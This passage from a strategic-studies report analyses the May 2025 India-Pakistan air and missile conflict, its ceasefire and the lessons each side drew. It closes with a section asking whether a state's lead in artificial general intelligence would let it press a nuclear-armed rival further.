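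How much this contributed to the losses is less clear. Destroying radars on the ground would not have stopped Pakistan's fighters or its Erieye aircraft from flying. In a 2026 book that Ladwig cites, the aviation historian Tom Cooper and his co-authors conclude that Pakistan missed the aircraft that carried out the strikes and shot at others on patrol inside India. Indian pilots also took risks. The Week's *Indian pilots deliberately exposed themselves to PAF jets during Op Sindoor* (2026) reports Fontanellaz's finding that one strike formation did not head straight for safety after dropping its bombs. India's restraint made losses more likely, but Pakistan also fought well.

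In the simple model earlier in this report, losses from ordinary fighting and the risk of nuclear war are separate. But on 7 May India seems to have accepted a higher risk of losing aircraft to lower the risk of escalation. Fear of escalation can therefore hold back the stronger side even when nobody mentions nuclear weapons, because the limits it accepts raise its likely losses in each attack.

### Drones against radars

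On the night of 7–8 May Pakistan sent drones against 15 places in northern and western India, by the Indian government's count. Most of the drones were cheap and did little harm. Ladwig thinks one purpose was to get India to switch on its radars so that Pakistan could locate them. India kept many of its radars off, combined data from other sensors into a shared picture of the sky, and used jamming and old but upgraded anti-aircraft guns against the smaller drones.

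Estimates of the size of the drone raids vary widely. Fontanellaz puts the first at over 300 drones and the second, the next night, at about 600. Layton gives 300 to 400 for a raid on 26 places, and cites an Indian estimate of about 600 for the whole conflict. In the Indian account, shooting at them took 750 short-range missiles and about 1,000 guns, a large effort against drones that were mostly decoys or crude weapons.

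India attacked Pakistan's air defences on the morning of 8 May. It used Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which can circle over an area and dive onto a radar, along with Banshee target drones, probably as decoys. India said it had put a radar at Lahore out of action. Pakistan admitted that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment, which is consistent with the Indian claim. The next night India sent armed drones against four more air-defence sites and said it had destroyed another radar. Clary knew of no commercial images confirming damage to the radars at Chunian and Pasrur, but Ladwig, writing nine months later, cites images that suggest they were damaged.

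India described its first counter-attack as "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Few Pakistanis could have seen it that way, because their military was still denying that it had sent any drones. To them, India had attacked Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, for no reason. Even a Pakistani who knew about the raids might have seen the reply as an escalation, since Pakistan's drones had gone to much smaller cities.

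The attacks on radars also made a larger attack easier. Crews who fear an anti-radar drone keep their radars off, so they can detect little more than if India had destroyed the radars. Pakistan could not know whether India was only protecting its pilots or preparing a larger attack.

### Eleven military sites on the last morning

It is still unclear who escalated first on the night of 9–10 May. Soon after midnight Indian time, Indian air defences apparently shot down a Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border. At about 1.45 am Pakistani time, a Pakistani military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that landed in its own state of Punjab, five of them on Amritsar. No evidence supports this claim. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted an excuse to use its own ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of a coming attack.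 About 45 minutes after the announcement, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, waking people in Islamabad.

India named 11 targets: seven air bases, a drone base at Murid and three radar sites. It attacked in two waves. Between about 2 and 5 am, aircraft well inside Indian airspace fired BrahMos, SCALP and Rampage missiles at targets up to 200 kilometres inside Pakistan, according to The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*, another account of the Swiss study. This wave concentrated on command posts, drones and runways. The second wave, at about 10 am, aimed to disrupt Pakistan's ability to keep its fighters and radar aircraft flying. It hit runway intersections at Sargodha, an F-16 maintenance hangar at Jacobabad and a hangar for Erieye aircraft at Bholari.

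India struck Sargodha even though Pakistan had just asked to talk. General Chauhan, by then retired as chief of defence staff, described the decision in August 2026. Brut's *Operation Sindoor* reports that Pakistan got in touch at about 10 am, around the time the air force chief asked Chauhan whether to attack as planned. Chauhan approved the strike because he wanted India to control the final blow (The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026)).

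Pakistan fired Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles that night, its first use of conventional ballistic missiles against India. It also sent the Turkish-made Yiha-III, a drone whose warhead is at most about a tenth the size of a BrahMos missile's. Pakistan claimed "major damages" at 15 air bases, while India admitted limited damage at four places. Damage from a small drone might not show up in satellite images, but a direct hit by a Fatah missile probably would. Clary therefore thinks most or all of the Fatah missiles either missed or were shot down.

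### How well the evidence supports each claim

| Claim | Best evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan shot down at least three Indian aircraft | Crash sites and identified wreckage (Clary; Theatrum Belli) | Well supported, though friendly fire is possible |
| Pakistan shot down seven, including four Rafales | Pakistani statements (Ali) | Number unsupported |
| India shot down five jets and an early-warning aircraft | Indian statements (Carnegie Endowment) | Possible but unproven |
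| India damaged at least six Pakistani airfields | Commercial satellite images (Clary) | Very well supported |
| India destroyed aircraft in their hangars | Images of damaged hangars, but not of destroyed aircraft (Clary) | Possible but unproven |
| Pakistan did major damage to 15 Indian air bases | Pakistani statements, with no supporting images (Clary) | Very doubtful |
| Pakistan destroyed part of an S-400 at Adampur | Pakistani statements, with no images of the wreck (Clary) | Doubtful |

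It is easier to tell that India hit the bases than how badly it damaged them. Jeffrey Lewis, who analyses satellite images at the Middlebury Institute, told The Washington Post that they had "suffered some damage, but not of the sort that would disable them". Fontanellaz writes that the missiles put Sargodha out of action. Both could be right, because a crater can close a runway for a few hours or days, and images from 11 May already showed repairs at Sargodha.

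Later images of Nur Khan point to heavier damage than people first thought. Damien Symon, a satellite imagery analyst, found that a whole group of buildings near the impact point was gone (IANS's *Op-Sindoor*). Pakistan may have demolished them itself, but it would have had little reason to if they were still usable.

An Indian government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), goes much further, saying the strikes destroyed about 20 per cent of the Pakistan Air Force's infrastructure. The published images don't support a figure anywhere near that. The difference matters because losing a fifth of the air force's facilities would be a step towards one of Kidwai's conditions for nuclear use, the destruction of a large part of the armed forces. If India mainly cratered runways and damaged hangars, it learned only that Pakistan will accept that level of damage without using nuclear weapons.

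Pakistani critics reject Fontanellaz's study altogether. Bilal (2026), in *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes*, says it "reads like an amplification of the aggressor's narrative". Fontanellaz also contributed an essay to a May 2026 collection from an Indian air-power think tank (CAPSS (2026)), which may add to their suspicion. But he concludes that Pakistan won the first night and lists Indian losses that India would not itemise. His account of the damage on 10 May largely matches independent satellite images. His account of the aircraft India says it destroyed is less well supported, and he admits that nobody can independently verify many of those claims.

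### Nur Khan and the Kirana Hills

The Nur Khan air base is less than 25 kilometres from Islamabad and houses drones and the aircraft that carry Pakistan's leaders. It shares a military cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, the nuclear headquarters that Kidwai used to run. Clary notes that the division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base, and that hitting a target near a nuclear headquarters is different from trying to hit the headquarters itself. India had ordinary military reasons to attack Nur Khan, which Ladwig calls a key command hub.

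India also knew how the strike would look. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed its air operations, paused during a briefing to say of the cantonment, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad." A former American official told The New York Times that Pakistan most fears losing its nuclear command and could have taken the strike as a warning that India was able to destroy it (Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025)). No public evidence shows how Pakistan's leaders understood the strike.

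The argument over whether India struck the Kirana Hills, about seven kilometres from Sargodha air base, has lasted much longer. Many analysts believe that Pakistan stores nuclear warheads in tunnels there. In May 2025 social media users posted videos of smoke over hills and false reports of a radiation leak, and at least one of the videos came from a different conflict. According to The Wire, Bharti told a reporter, "Thank you for telling us that Kirana Hills houses some nuclear installations." He denied that India had struck the site.

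In July, Symon published better evidence, an image taken in June that showed an impact on one of the hillsides. He saw nothing of value near the impact and no damage to the more distant tunnels, and guessed that India had fired a warning shot. Cooper made a stronger claim in February 2026, saying that India had deliberately attacked the nuclear site and so forced Pakistan to seek a ceasefire (Sharma, 2026, *Renowned Aviation Expert Claims India Struck Pakistan's Kirana Hills Nuclear Facility*).

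Chauhan gave a different explanation in August 2026. He said India had not targeted the hills, but one of its circling drones may have hit them by accident after it looked for radars near Sargodha, found none and ran out of fuel, as Telangana Today's *Loitering munition may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2026) reports. Chauhan had an obvious reason to deny a deliberate attack on a nuclear site. Still, his account fits Symon's image of a shallow impact on an empty hillside, and it was an awkward admission after Bharti's flat denial.

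The reported Indian strikes on underground complexes at Murid and near Sargodha do not fit so well. India never announced them, but Fontanellaz says that satellite images confirm them. In Ladwig's summary, the missiles hit the entrances. There is separate evidence for Murid, where images show a crater three metres wide close to an underground site (The Hitavada's *Extensive Damages IAF strikes created 3-meter wide crater at Murid air base*). If Fontanellaz is right about Sargodha, India was probably aiming at the complex, because a drone that had run out of fuel would be very unlikely to hit a tunnel entrance by chance. But Symon saw no damage to the tunnels in the Kirana Hills, and an underground complex near an air base does not have to contain warheads. Ladwig finds no evidence that India aimed at nuclear weapons.

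On the available evidence, an Indian weapon probably hit the Kirana Hills, but nobody has shown that India meant to attack a nuclear site. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them every January. Akhtar thinks the agreement held in 2025, at least for the sites on those lists.

If Chauhan is right, a stray Indian drone crashed into what may be a store of nuclear warheads, within days of India's first attacks on Pakistani radars and possibly on the same morning as its missile strikes on Sargodha. In that case, Indian commanders ran this risk without choosing to. Jervis and Schelling worried about this kind of accident, which careful targeting cannot fully prevent.

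### What India left alone

India mostly kept its pilots on its own side of the border. Clary found no evidence that a crewed aircraft from either country had crossed. Fontanellaz says only one formation did, a group of Rafales or Mirages that flew into Pakistan at very low altitude on 7 May to drop guided bombs. Both say India was still firing from a distance on the last day, when it had done the most to weaken Pakistan's air defences.

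Neither side's ground forces tried to seize territory. Along the Line of Control, soldiers fired rifles, mortars, artillery, anti-tank missiles and some tank guns, mostly from fixed positions. More than 50 people died there, possibly more than in all the missile and drone attacks combined, but neither army tried to keep any of the other's posts. Further south, along the international border, their ground forces did not exchange fire.

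The Indian navy sent out its carrier group with MiG-29K fighters but did not attack. A Pakistani officer reportedly called India on the morning of 10 May, worried that a strike on the port of Karachi was imminent, but none came. India also avoided power stations, factories and other economic targets, as far as outside observers can tell. It never began a long air campaign to destroy Pakistan's air force.

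India did not come close to meeting most of the conditions on Kidwai's list. It took no land, and the damage to Pakistan's forces was small compared with their size. It came closest to strangling the economy by suspending the water treaty, but a naval blockade would have done so much faster. Pakistan also held back by not attacking India's strategic forces and by relying mainly, for three nights, on weapons too small to do much damage.

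Indian officers call this style of fighting "non-contact warfare". Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026), in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*, define it as missile and drone strikes combined with cyber operations and propaganda, without ground incursions. It is attractive to India, which faces a nuclear-armed rival, because few people die, India can stop at any moment, and Pakistan has no Indian tanks to target with its Nasr missiles.

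But Lalwani and colleagues doubt that strikes from a distance achieve much. Such strikes cause limited pain, leave most of the enemy's forces intact and demand so little of the attacker that they prove little about its resolve. Indian officials themselves expect more attacks from Pakistan. India showed in May 2025 that it could bomb a nuclear-armed state's air bases, but not that this would make Pakistan give up anything important.

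### How far ahead India was

Pakistan fought on roughly equal terms in the air on the first night, partly because it had Chinese fighters, air-to-air missiles and air defences designed to share information with one another. *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, takes the fighting as proof that this network works. That is a fair description of 7 May, but it does not explain why the same network failed to protect the air bases three days later. Lalwani and colleagues conclude that Pakistan currently has no defence against the BrahMos.

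China may have helped during the fighting as well. A senior Indian general said Pakistan was getting "live inputs" about Indian forces, and Lalwani and colleagues accept that China supplied intelligence and help with targeting. Pakistan denies it. Ladwig finds such help plausible but knows of no independent confirmation. The general also had a reason to make the claim, because losing aircraft to Pakistan and China together is less embarrassing than losing them to Pakistan alone.

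India also had weaknesses. It could not track Pakistan's air force continuously, many of its drones used easily jammed radio frequencies, and its armed services shared information slowly. An Indian analyst quoted by Lalwani and colleagues thinks that in a short war Pakistan is "close to equaling India operationally" in missiles, drones and radar aircraft. A longer war would probably favour India, which has larger forces and a larger economy, but it would also give Pakistan more time and more reason to consider using nuclear weapons.

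India had a limited but important advantage in the air, because it could hit fixed targets across much of Pakistan and stop most of what Pakistan fired back. Fontanellaz believes that India had won air superiority by the morning of 10 May, but that is probably too strong. An air force with air superiority can fly over enemy territory, and India still kept its pilots out of Pakistani airspace. Clary takes this as a sign that India respected Pakistan's defences to the end.

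That lead was expensive, since a BrahMos costs about $5 million and 200 would cost $1 billion. Lalwani and colleagues doubt that India can afford to build or fire them in large numbers. But India still had options on 10 May. Skardu, in the far north of Pakistani-administered territory, is not among the 11 targets that India named, but Chauhan has since revealed that India had plans to strike it.

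## How the May 2025 fighting ended and what each side concluded

India stopped its strikes on 10 May 2025 with more waves planned. The Indian government says that it had achieved its aims and that Pakistan asked for a ceasefire. Pakistan credits American diplomacy, and Sood notes that Donald Trump has repeatedly claimed he prevented a nuclear war. The order of events over the last two days helps test these accounts, because a phone call or a nuclear signal can't have caused a decision made before it.

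### How Washington changed its mind

On 8 May, while India and Pakistan were sending drones at each other, Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". He hoped it would not turn into a regional or nuclear war, but wanted the United States to stay out of it. But according to McClafferty, Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, phoned both governments that day to ask them to calm things down.

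A day later, Vance called Narendra Modi. Clary reconstructs the change from CNN's reporting in a paper for the Stimson Center. Officials in Washington received what CNN called "alarming intelligence" on the morning of 9 May. At about noon, or 9.30 pm in India, Vance told Modi there was a high probability of "dramatic escalation" over the weekend. At roughly the same time, a Pakistani military spokesman rejected calls for restraint, saying that the Indians "should take a hit" for the damage they had done.

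Vance was right about the weekend. Within hours both countries launched their heaviest attacks of the conflict.

### What the intelligence could have been

The New York Times reported that American officials grew alarmed after India hit Nur Khan air base, because Pakistan might take the strike as a threat to its nuclear command. Clary objects that the timing does not fit. The missiles landed at about 3 am Indian time on 10 May, five and a half hours after Vance's call, so the strike cannot have prompted the call, though it may explain why Rubio was so busy that night.

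The same objection applies to a second explanation. Sood writes that Washington changed its assessment after it detected further cross-border attacks and heard that Pakistan planned to convene its National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. News of the meeting became public only on the morning of 10 May. American intelligence could have learned of it earlier, but that is a guess.

The Wall Street Journal offered a third explanation in August 2025, that the United States had intelligence that India had launched a BrahMos missile at Pakistan. McClafferty includes this in her chronology for 9 May. If the launch was part of the attack that began that night, it came too late to explain the call. If it was earlier, it is hard to see why it caused such alarm, since debris suggests that India had already fired BrahMos missiles on 7 May.

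Clary suggests two other possibilities. The Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing to fire its conventional Fatah missiles. He doubts this would have been enough, because American analysts had watched many such launches in Ukraine and the Middle East. Or they may have seen a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. Such signs had brought Washington into earlier crises, and Pakistan sometimes seems to have intended them mainly for the Americans to see.

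Clary's argument depends partly on CNN's unnamed officials, but Sood also puts Vance's call on the evening of 9 May in India, which is early enough to rule out the attack on Nur Khan as the reason for it. Vance warned about what would happen next, so the intelligence was probably about preparations, which may not have been nuclear. India was hours away from attacking 11 military sites and Pakistan was about to use ballistic missiles, which would have justified a warning of dramatic escalation even if no warheads had moved.

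### The nuclear meeting that Pakistan announced and denied

At 7.30 am Pakistani time on 10 May, Reuters, citing Pakistan's military, reported that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said no meeting had been scheduled.

Sood concludes that, with the one exception of the reported meeting, neither country made nuclear threats or gestures that raised the prospect of nuclear escalation. Clary thinks the announcement would have been the most overt nuclear signal of the conflict, but also finds less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises.

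The announcement was probably a signal, though not a threat. It reminded everyone that Pakistan had nuclear weapons but did not specify what would lead Pakistan to use them. Pakistan's military had also publicised a meeting of the same body during the 2019 crisis, so it knew how foreigners would react. The military and the defence minister may simply have miscommunicated, but that would have been surprising just five hours after missiles hit a base near the nuclear headquarters.

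The announcement was more likely aimed at Washington than at Delhi. About half an hour after the Reuters report, the State Department published a summary of a call in which Rubio offered Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, American help in "starting constructive talks". The offer mattered to Pakistan because India has insisted since 1972 that the two countries settle their disputes without outsiders. Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call, and that Pakistan then dropped the meeting to leave time for a ceasefire. But only the time of the summary is known, so the call may have come before the announcement.

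### From the first phone call to the ceasefire

Most of the times below come from Clary, converted to Indian time. Fontanellaz's study gives the time of the second wave of strikes, and McClafferty gives the hour the ceasefire took effect.

| Indian time, 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| About 3 am | Indian missiles hit Nur Khan |
| 8 am | Reuters reports the National Command Authority meeting |
| 8.30 am | The State Department publishes a summary of Rubio's call with Munir |
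| 9.15 am | Pakistan's head of military operations calls his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| About 10 am | India's second wave hits Sargodha, Jacobabad and Bholari |
| About 11 am | Asif denies the meeting; Indian officials say they will not escalate if Pakistan does not |
| 11.30 am | The State Department publishes a summary of Rubio's call with the Indian foreign minister, S. Jaishankar |
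| Soon after noon | Pakistan asks again, through its mission in Delhi, for a call between the two militaries |
| 1.15 pm | The two heads of military operations speak briefly |
| 3.30 pm | They agree on a ceasefire from 5 pm |
| 5.25 pm | Trump announces the ceasefire |
| About 6 pm | India announces it, without mentioning the United States |

India officially says the call went unanswered because the officer, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, was in meetings. Clary suspects the government was still deciding what Ghai should say. General Chauhan is blunter, saying in Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) that India was determined to achieve its military objectives before it considered a ceasefire.

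Pakistan first tried the hotline about 45 minutes after the State Department published its summary of Rubio's call with Munir, which supports the American claim to have persuaded Pakistan first. An Indian journalist close to the government reported that Rubio then told Jaishankar that Pakistan was willing to stop fighting, and that Jaishankar insisted the offer come through the military hotline. India could therefore say, accurately, that the two militaries had agreed the ceasefire between themselves, although Rubio had already relayed Pakistan's offer.

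Rubio also said the two countries would start talks "on a broad set of issues at a neutral site", but India quickly denied agreeing to either the issues or the site. Trump later said he had used trade to get the ceasefire, which India also denies. McClafferty found that many of the people she interviewed still did not know what Washington had offered. She also notes that Saudi Arabia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Britain had been urging restraint, though Clary could not tell whether the Saudi or Iranian visits had any effect.

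India and Pakistan had few ways to do this without help. Shortly before the fighting, Pakistan made its intelligence chief national security adviser so that he could talk to his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, but Pakistan's military said the two never spoke directly. McClafferty writes that the military hotline kept some credibility throughout the crisis, while Sood complains that the two governments neglect their established channels when they need them most. Events on the morning of 10 May partly support both views. The hotline did produce a ceasefire, but more than six hours after Pakistan's first attempt, and India bombed three more air bases in the meantime.

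### Why India stopped

American pressure did not stop India from escalating. On the night of 9 May, a few hours after Vance warned Modi about escalation, India made its largest attack on Pakistani military sites since 1971. Pakistan's nuclear signal did not stop India's second wave either, which came about two hours after the Reuters report and before Asif had denied it. The warning and the signal may have discouraged a third wave, but Pakistan had asked for a ceasefire by then, which is a simpler explanation for why there wasn't one.

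Pakistan had several reasons to ask: it was under heavy attack, Rubio was offering it something, and, according to Chauhan, it believed its own strikes had worked. Clary had suggested much the same a year earlier, noting that Pakistan's leaders agreed to stop long before anyone could have assessed the damage to Indian bases. Chauhan has little reason to invent that belief, because it weakens the simpler Indian account that Pakistan gave in. Indian media also reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command system, but only Indian sources support that claim.

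The evidence that India had achieved its aims is mixed. India had said since 7 May that it would stop if Pakistan did, and it kept to this, which supports the claim. But the aims were so vague that India could reasonably have declared them met at almost any time, whether on the first night, on the fourth day or a week later. Outlook India's *Operation Sindoor* (2026) reports Chauhan's recollection that Modi told the armed forces to "teach Pakistan a big lesson" and left the timing to them.

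Pakistan's request to stop made India's choice much easier. Another wave of strikes would then have brought India very little (a small *b* in the earlier model), while the danger and expense would have continued. India had reason to stop even if its fear of nuclear war had not grown. It had also just made the last big strike, which Chauhan says was one of its goals.

Nuclear danger probably had more influence on what India set out to do. India planned to punish Pakistan with missiles and without a ground attack, so it had accepted a limit before the fighting began. McClafferty writes that India was careful not to position its ground forces for an attack across the international border, which would have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. She infers this intent from India's behaviour, since the Indian government has not published its reasons.

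Some of the Indians she interviewed were confident within that limit. One former officer said he had been sure that the Nur Khan strike would not lead to nuclear war, because a nuclear exchange would hurt "both sides equally badly". The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* explains why such confidence is hard to justify. It adds thick fog to Thomas Schelling's image of nuclear risk as a curved slope on which people may slip, so they can find out how steep the slope is only by taking another step. By 10 May India had escalated several times without setting off a nuclear war, but this proved little about whether it could safely escalate again.

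Pakistan's request best explains why India stopped when it did, and American diplomacy helped bring about that request. The influence of nuclear risk is the hardest to test. It may explain why India never considered a much larger war and why the United States intervened, but there is no good evidence that it determined what happened on the last morning.

### Modi's policy on future attacks

In a speech on 12 May, Modi said India had only paused its operation and that its response was the "new normal". McClafferty quotes his three rules: India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Sood adds that Modi called terrorism an act of war and ruled out talks and trade while it continued.

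Modi's rule on nuclear blackmail covers only strikes on terrorist bases. He promised to carry them out whatever Pakistan threatened, as India had already done in 2019 and 2025. He did not promise to invade Pakistan or destroy its army, the cases in which a nuclear threat would be easiest to believe.

The third rule could change more. Sood takes it as notice to Pakistan's army that India's next response may not be limited to terrorist targets. India would then be free to attack Pakistan's air defences, which it left alone on 7 May 2025, when it lost aircraft. Dawn's *The India-Pakistan Doomsday Machine* describes a scenario in which the Indian government responds to another attack in India by first launching missile strikes on dozens of Pakistani military installations, then says it is satisfied as long as Pakistan does not fire back. It is hard to imagine any Pakistani government accepting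 those terms.

Modi's rules also limit his own choices. Many Indians criticised the ceasefire, and some abused senior officials online for agreeing to it. McClafferty warns of a "commitment trap", in which a leader who has promised to retaliate must do so or look weak. A small militant group could then start a war between two nuclear-armed states by killing enough people, whether or not Pakistan's government wanted the attack.

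India had not softened its position by the following summer. Outlook India's *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) describes a policy that stresses deterrence, terrorism and Pakistani-held Kashmir, and leaves less room for talks. In October 2026 India's air chief, A. P. Singh, was still citing the conflict as proof of how quickly his force could enter combat, according to Hindustan Times' *Op Sindoor showed IAF's combat swiftness* (2026).

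### Pakistan's restored deterrence and its rocket force

Pakistan's foreign ministry drew the opposite lesson, saying on 16 May 2025 that Pakistan's counterstrikes had strengthened its deterrence and "dispelled any illusion of India's conventional superiority". Pakistani analysts whom McClafferty cites argue that India's failure to make significant gains shows that deterrence held.

As in 2019, Pakistan's policy of full spectrum deterrence did not prevent a conventional attack, and this time India bombed Pakistan on four consecutive days. The policy may have worked if its goal was only to prevent an invasion, but India showed no sign of wanting to invade.

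Pakistan's preparations suggest that it was less satisfied than it said. Within months it was creating a rocket force for conventional missiles like the Fatah series it had used in May. Most or all of its missiles seem to have missed or been shot down on 10 May, and the new force would let it hit back harder without using nuclear weapons. In South Asian Voices, Abhishek Saxena (2025) asks whether the force would make nuclear escalation less likely or more likely.

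More conventional missiles could easily reduce the risk of nuclear war in one way and raise it in others. They would give Pakistan's leaders an option between sending drones and threatening nuclear war. But Pakistan also has nuclear ballistic missiles with ranges of a few hundred kilometres, and an Indian radar crew that sees a missile coming cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear. India would also have good military reasons to attack the conventional launchers, and might destroy nuclear ones by mistake.

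Pakistan's language has become harsher too. In May 2025 its foreign ministry praised its "restrained response". In August 2026, after an Indian documentary celebrated the operation, Pakistan's military promised a "disproportionate response" to any new attack, as Pakistan Link's *India's Quest for Narrative Dominance over 2025 Conflict Finds No Takers* (2026) reports. The military also said it had shot down eight Indian aircraft, two more than it had claimed during the conflict.

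### Why the next fight may start higher

One of McClafferty's interviewees said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but from where the last one ended on 10 May. Cruise missiles and strikes on air bases, which were shocking in 2025, may look like the minimum response next time, and a government that wants to show extra anger will have to go further.

Elizabeth Threlkeld, who directs the Stimson Center's South Asia programme, makes a similar forecast in *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). She finds that both militaries have spent the year since the conflict learning to do more damage. Both think the next war will depend on striking faster, farther and in greater volume, and they are buying weapons and reorganising their forces to do it. Their leaders also seem increasingly sure that heavier conventional fighting would not lead to nuclear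 war. When India's army chief warned Pakistan to behave if it wanted to "remain on the world map", Pakistan's military threatened to hit the most distant parts of India.

Threlkeld argues that deliberate nuclear use is less likely in a missile war than in a ground war, because no tanks are advancing on Pakistani cities, but that new weapons and more sensitive targets make nuclear use by mistake more likely. Two accidents illustrate the risk of a mistake. In 2022, in peacetime, India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. In 2025, a stray Indian drone, probably a Harop according to NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026), may have hit the Kirana Hills, a suspected warhead store. Pakistan did not escalate over either incident, but it might be less patient during a larger missile attack, with fake videos of surrendering leaders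 spreading online, as they did in 2025.

McClafferty thinks the next crisis could be closer to brinkmanship if India and Pakistan lose some of the control over escalation they believed they had in 2025. India's larger forces would then give it less of an advantage.

Outside help may also be harder to arrange in a future crisis. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, observes that despite the new weapons, the crisis ended in a familiar way, with the United States arranging a ceasefire. But Trump's boasts about it have annoyed India, and Threlkeld expects them to make mediation more difficult. She wants Washington to rehearse its decisions and support quiet talks between India and Pakistan. If leaders in Delhi and Islamabad take bigger risks because they expect the United States to step in, another slow start like Vance's could be very dangerous.

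Dhruva Jaishankar, in *China, Pakistan, and the Prospects of War*, thinks a limited war between India and Pakistan is perhaps more likely in the next three years than at any time in the previous 25. He links this to Pakistan's growing military ties with China. Clary also expects crises to keep getting worse, but thinks the losses from this one will make both sides more careful for a while.

These predictions rest on three cases, which are too few to establish a rule. India's responses grew from 2016 to 2019 and again in 2025, but India used no military force after a much deadlier attack in 2008. The forecast about weapons is more reliable. Both countries are acquiring weapons that would let them do more damage in the first hours of a conflict, when their leaders would know least about what the other side intended.

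## Whether an AGI lead would let the stronger side press further

Suppose that one state has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and its nuclear-armed rival does not. Everything that follows also assumes that the rival's nuclear deterrent survives, so that after any attack the rival could still destroy some of the leading state's cities. The leading state then faces the same kind of limit on how far it can press as the Soviet Union, India and China did, but has far better weapons. If the deterrent did not survive, the leading state would have little to fear from nuclear retaliation and almost no such limit.

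### Subnuclear dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that advanced AI could bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state "project power widely and subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence". A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leading state's mercy. Sensors that exposed every missile submarine, or a shield that stopped every missile, could give a state a strategic monopoly. As long as a rival's deterrent survives, the leading state can have at most subnuclear dominance.

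Their three examples of weapons that might bring it about are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that release an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that burns out electronics), and next-generation drones.

Using these weapons would be dangerous even though they wouldn't hit the rival's warheads. A cyberattack that shut down Pakistan's power stations, banks and ports would come close to strangling its economy, which is one of Kidwai's conditions for nuclear use. An electromagnetic pulse over Rawalpindi could cut off Pakistan's leaders from their nuclear forces, and they might take it for the start of a disarming strike. Drones are the easiest of the three to use on a small scale. A state with subnuclear dominance could therefore still be unable to use most of it against a nuclear-armed rival.

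### Why a lead could matter a great deal

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares a lead in AI to America's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could be just as decisive, because billions of automated researchers would get through decades of military development in that time.

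Iraq lost about 100 tanks for each one the coalition lost. None of the stronger sides in the four fights had an advantage like that. At Kargil, the two armies' losses were of the same order of magnitude.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War can't show how far such an advantage would go against a nuclear-armed state. The coalition also stopped once it had freed Kuwait and did not march on Baghdad, so even a state with overwhelming superiority and no nuclear retaliation to fear may settle for a limited aim.

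A better reason to expect a lead to matter is that it could remove many of the ordinary losses and expenses that held the stronger side back. At Kargil, cheap armed drones might have done much of the fighting done by infantry who climbed under fire. In 1969, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to fear a long land war if it had had an army of robots and the factories to replace those it lost. Cheap unmanned weapons could also have spared India the aircraft it lost in May 2025 and the high cost of its BrahMos missiles.

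People who think fear of nuclear war did most to restrain the stronger side in past fights should expect an AGI lead to change little, because the rival would still have its warheads. Those who credit mountains, casualties and limited arsenals should expect it to change a lot.

AI might also make war politically easier. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports interviews with senior American national security figures, some of whom worried about this and about "riskless warfare" coming to seem normal. A government that can attack without risking soldiers has fewer deaths to justify to its public. It also has no pilots for the enemy to capture, as Pakistan captured an Indian pilot in 2019.

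Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think an AGI lead would matter most far from the rival's own territory, in the places the rival cares least about. Nuclear powers generally don't threaten nuclear war over proxy wars, so the side with better conventional forces can expect to win them. If China led in AGI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The Galwan clash fits this view, since neither side could believably have threatened nuclear war over an empty valley.

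### What AI can already do

Of the three examples of subnuclear weapons, the cyberweapon is probably the closest to what existing AI can do. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, and cite AI models' rapid improvement in cybersecurity as an example. A state might therefore gain a lead in cyberattack before anybody has AGI. Software is also easy to copy, so a state with a good AI hacker could run thousands of them and would not have to ration its attacks the way India has to ration its cruise missiles.

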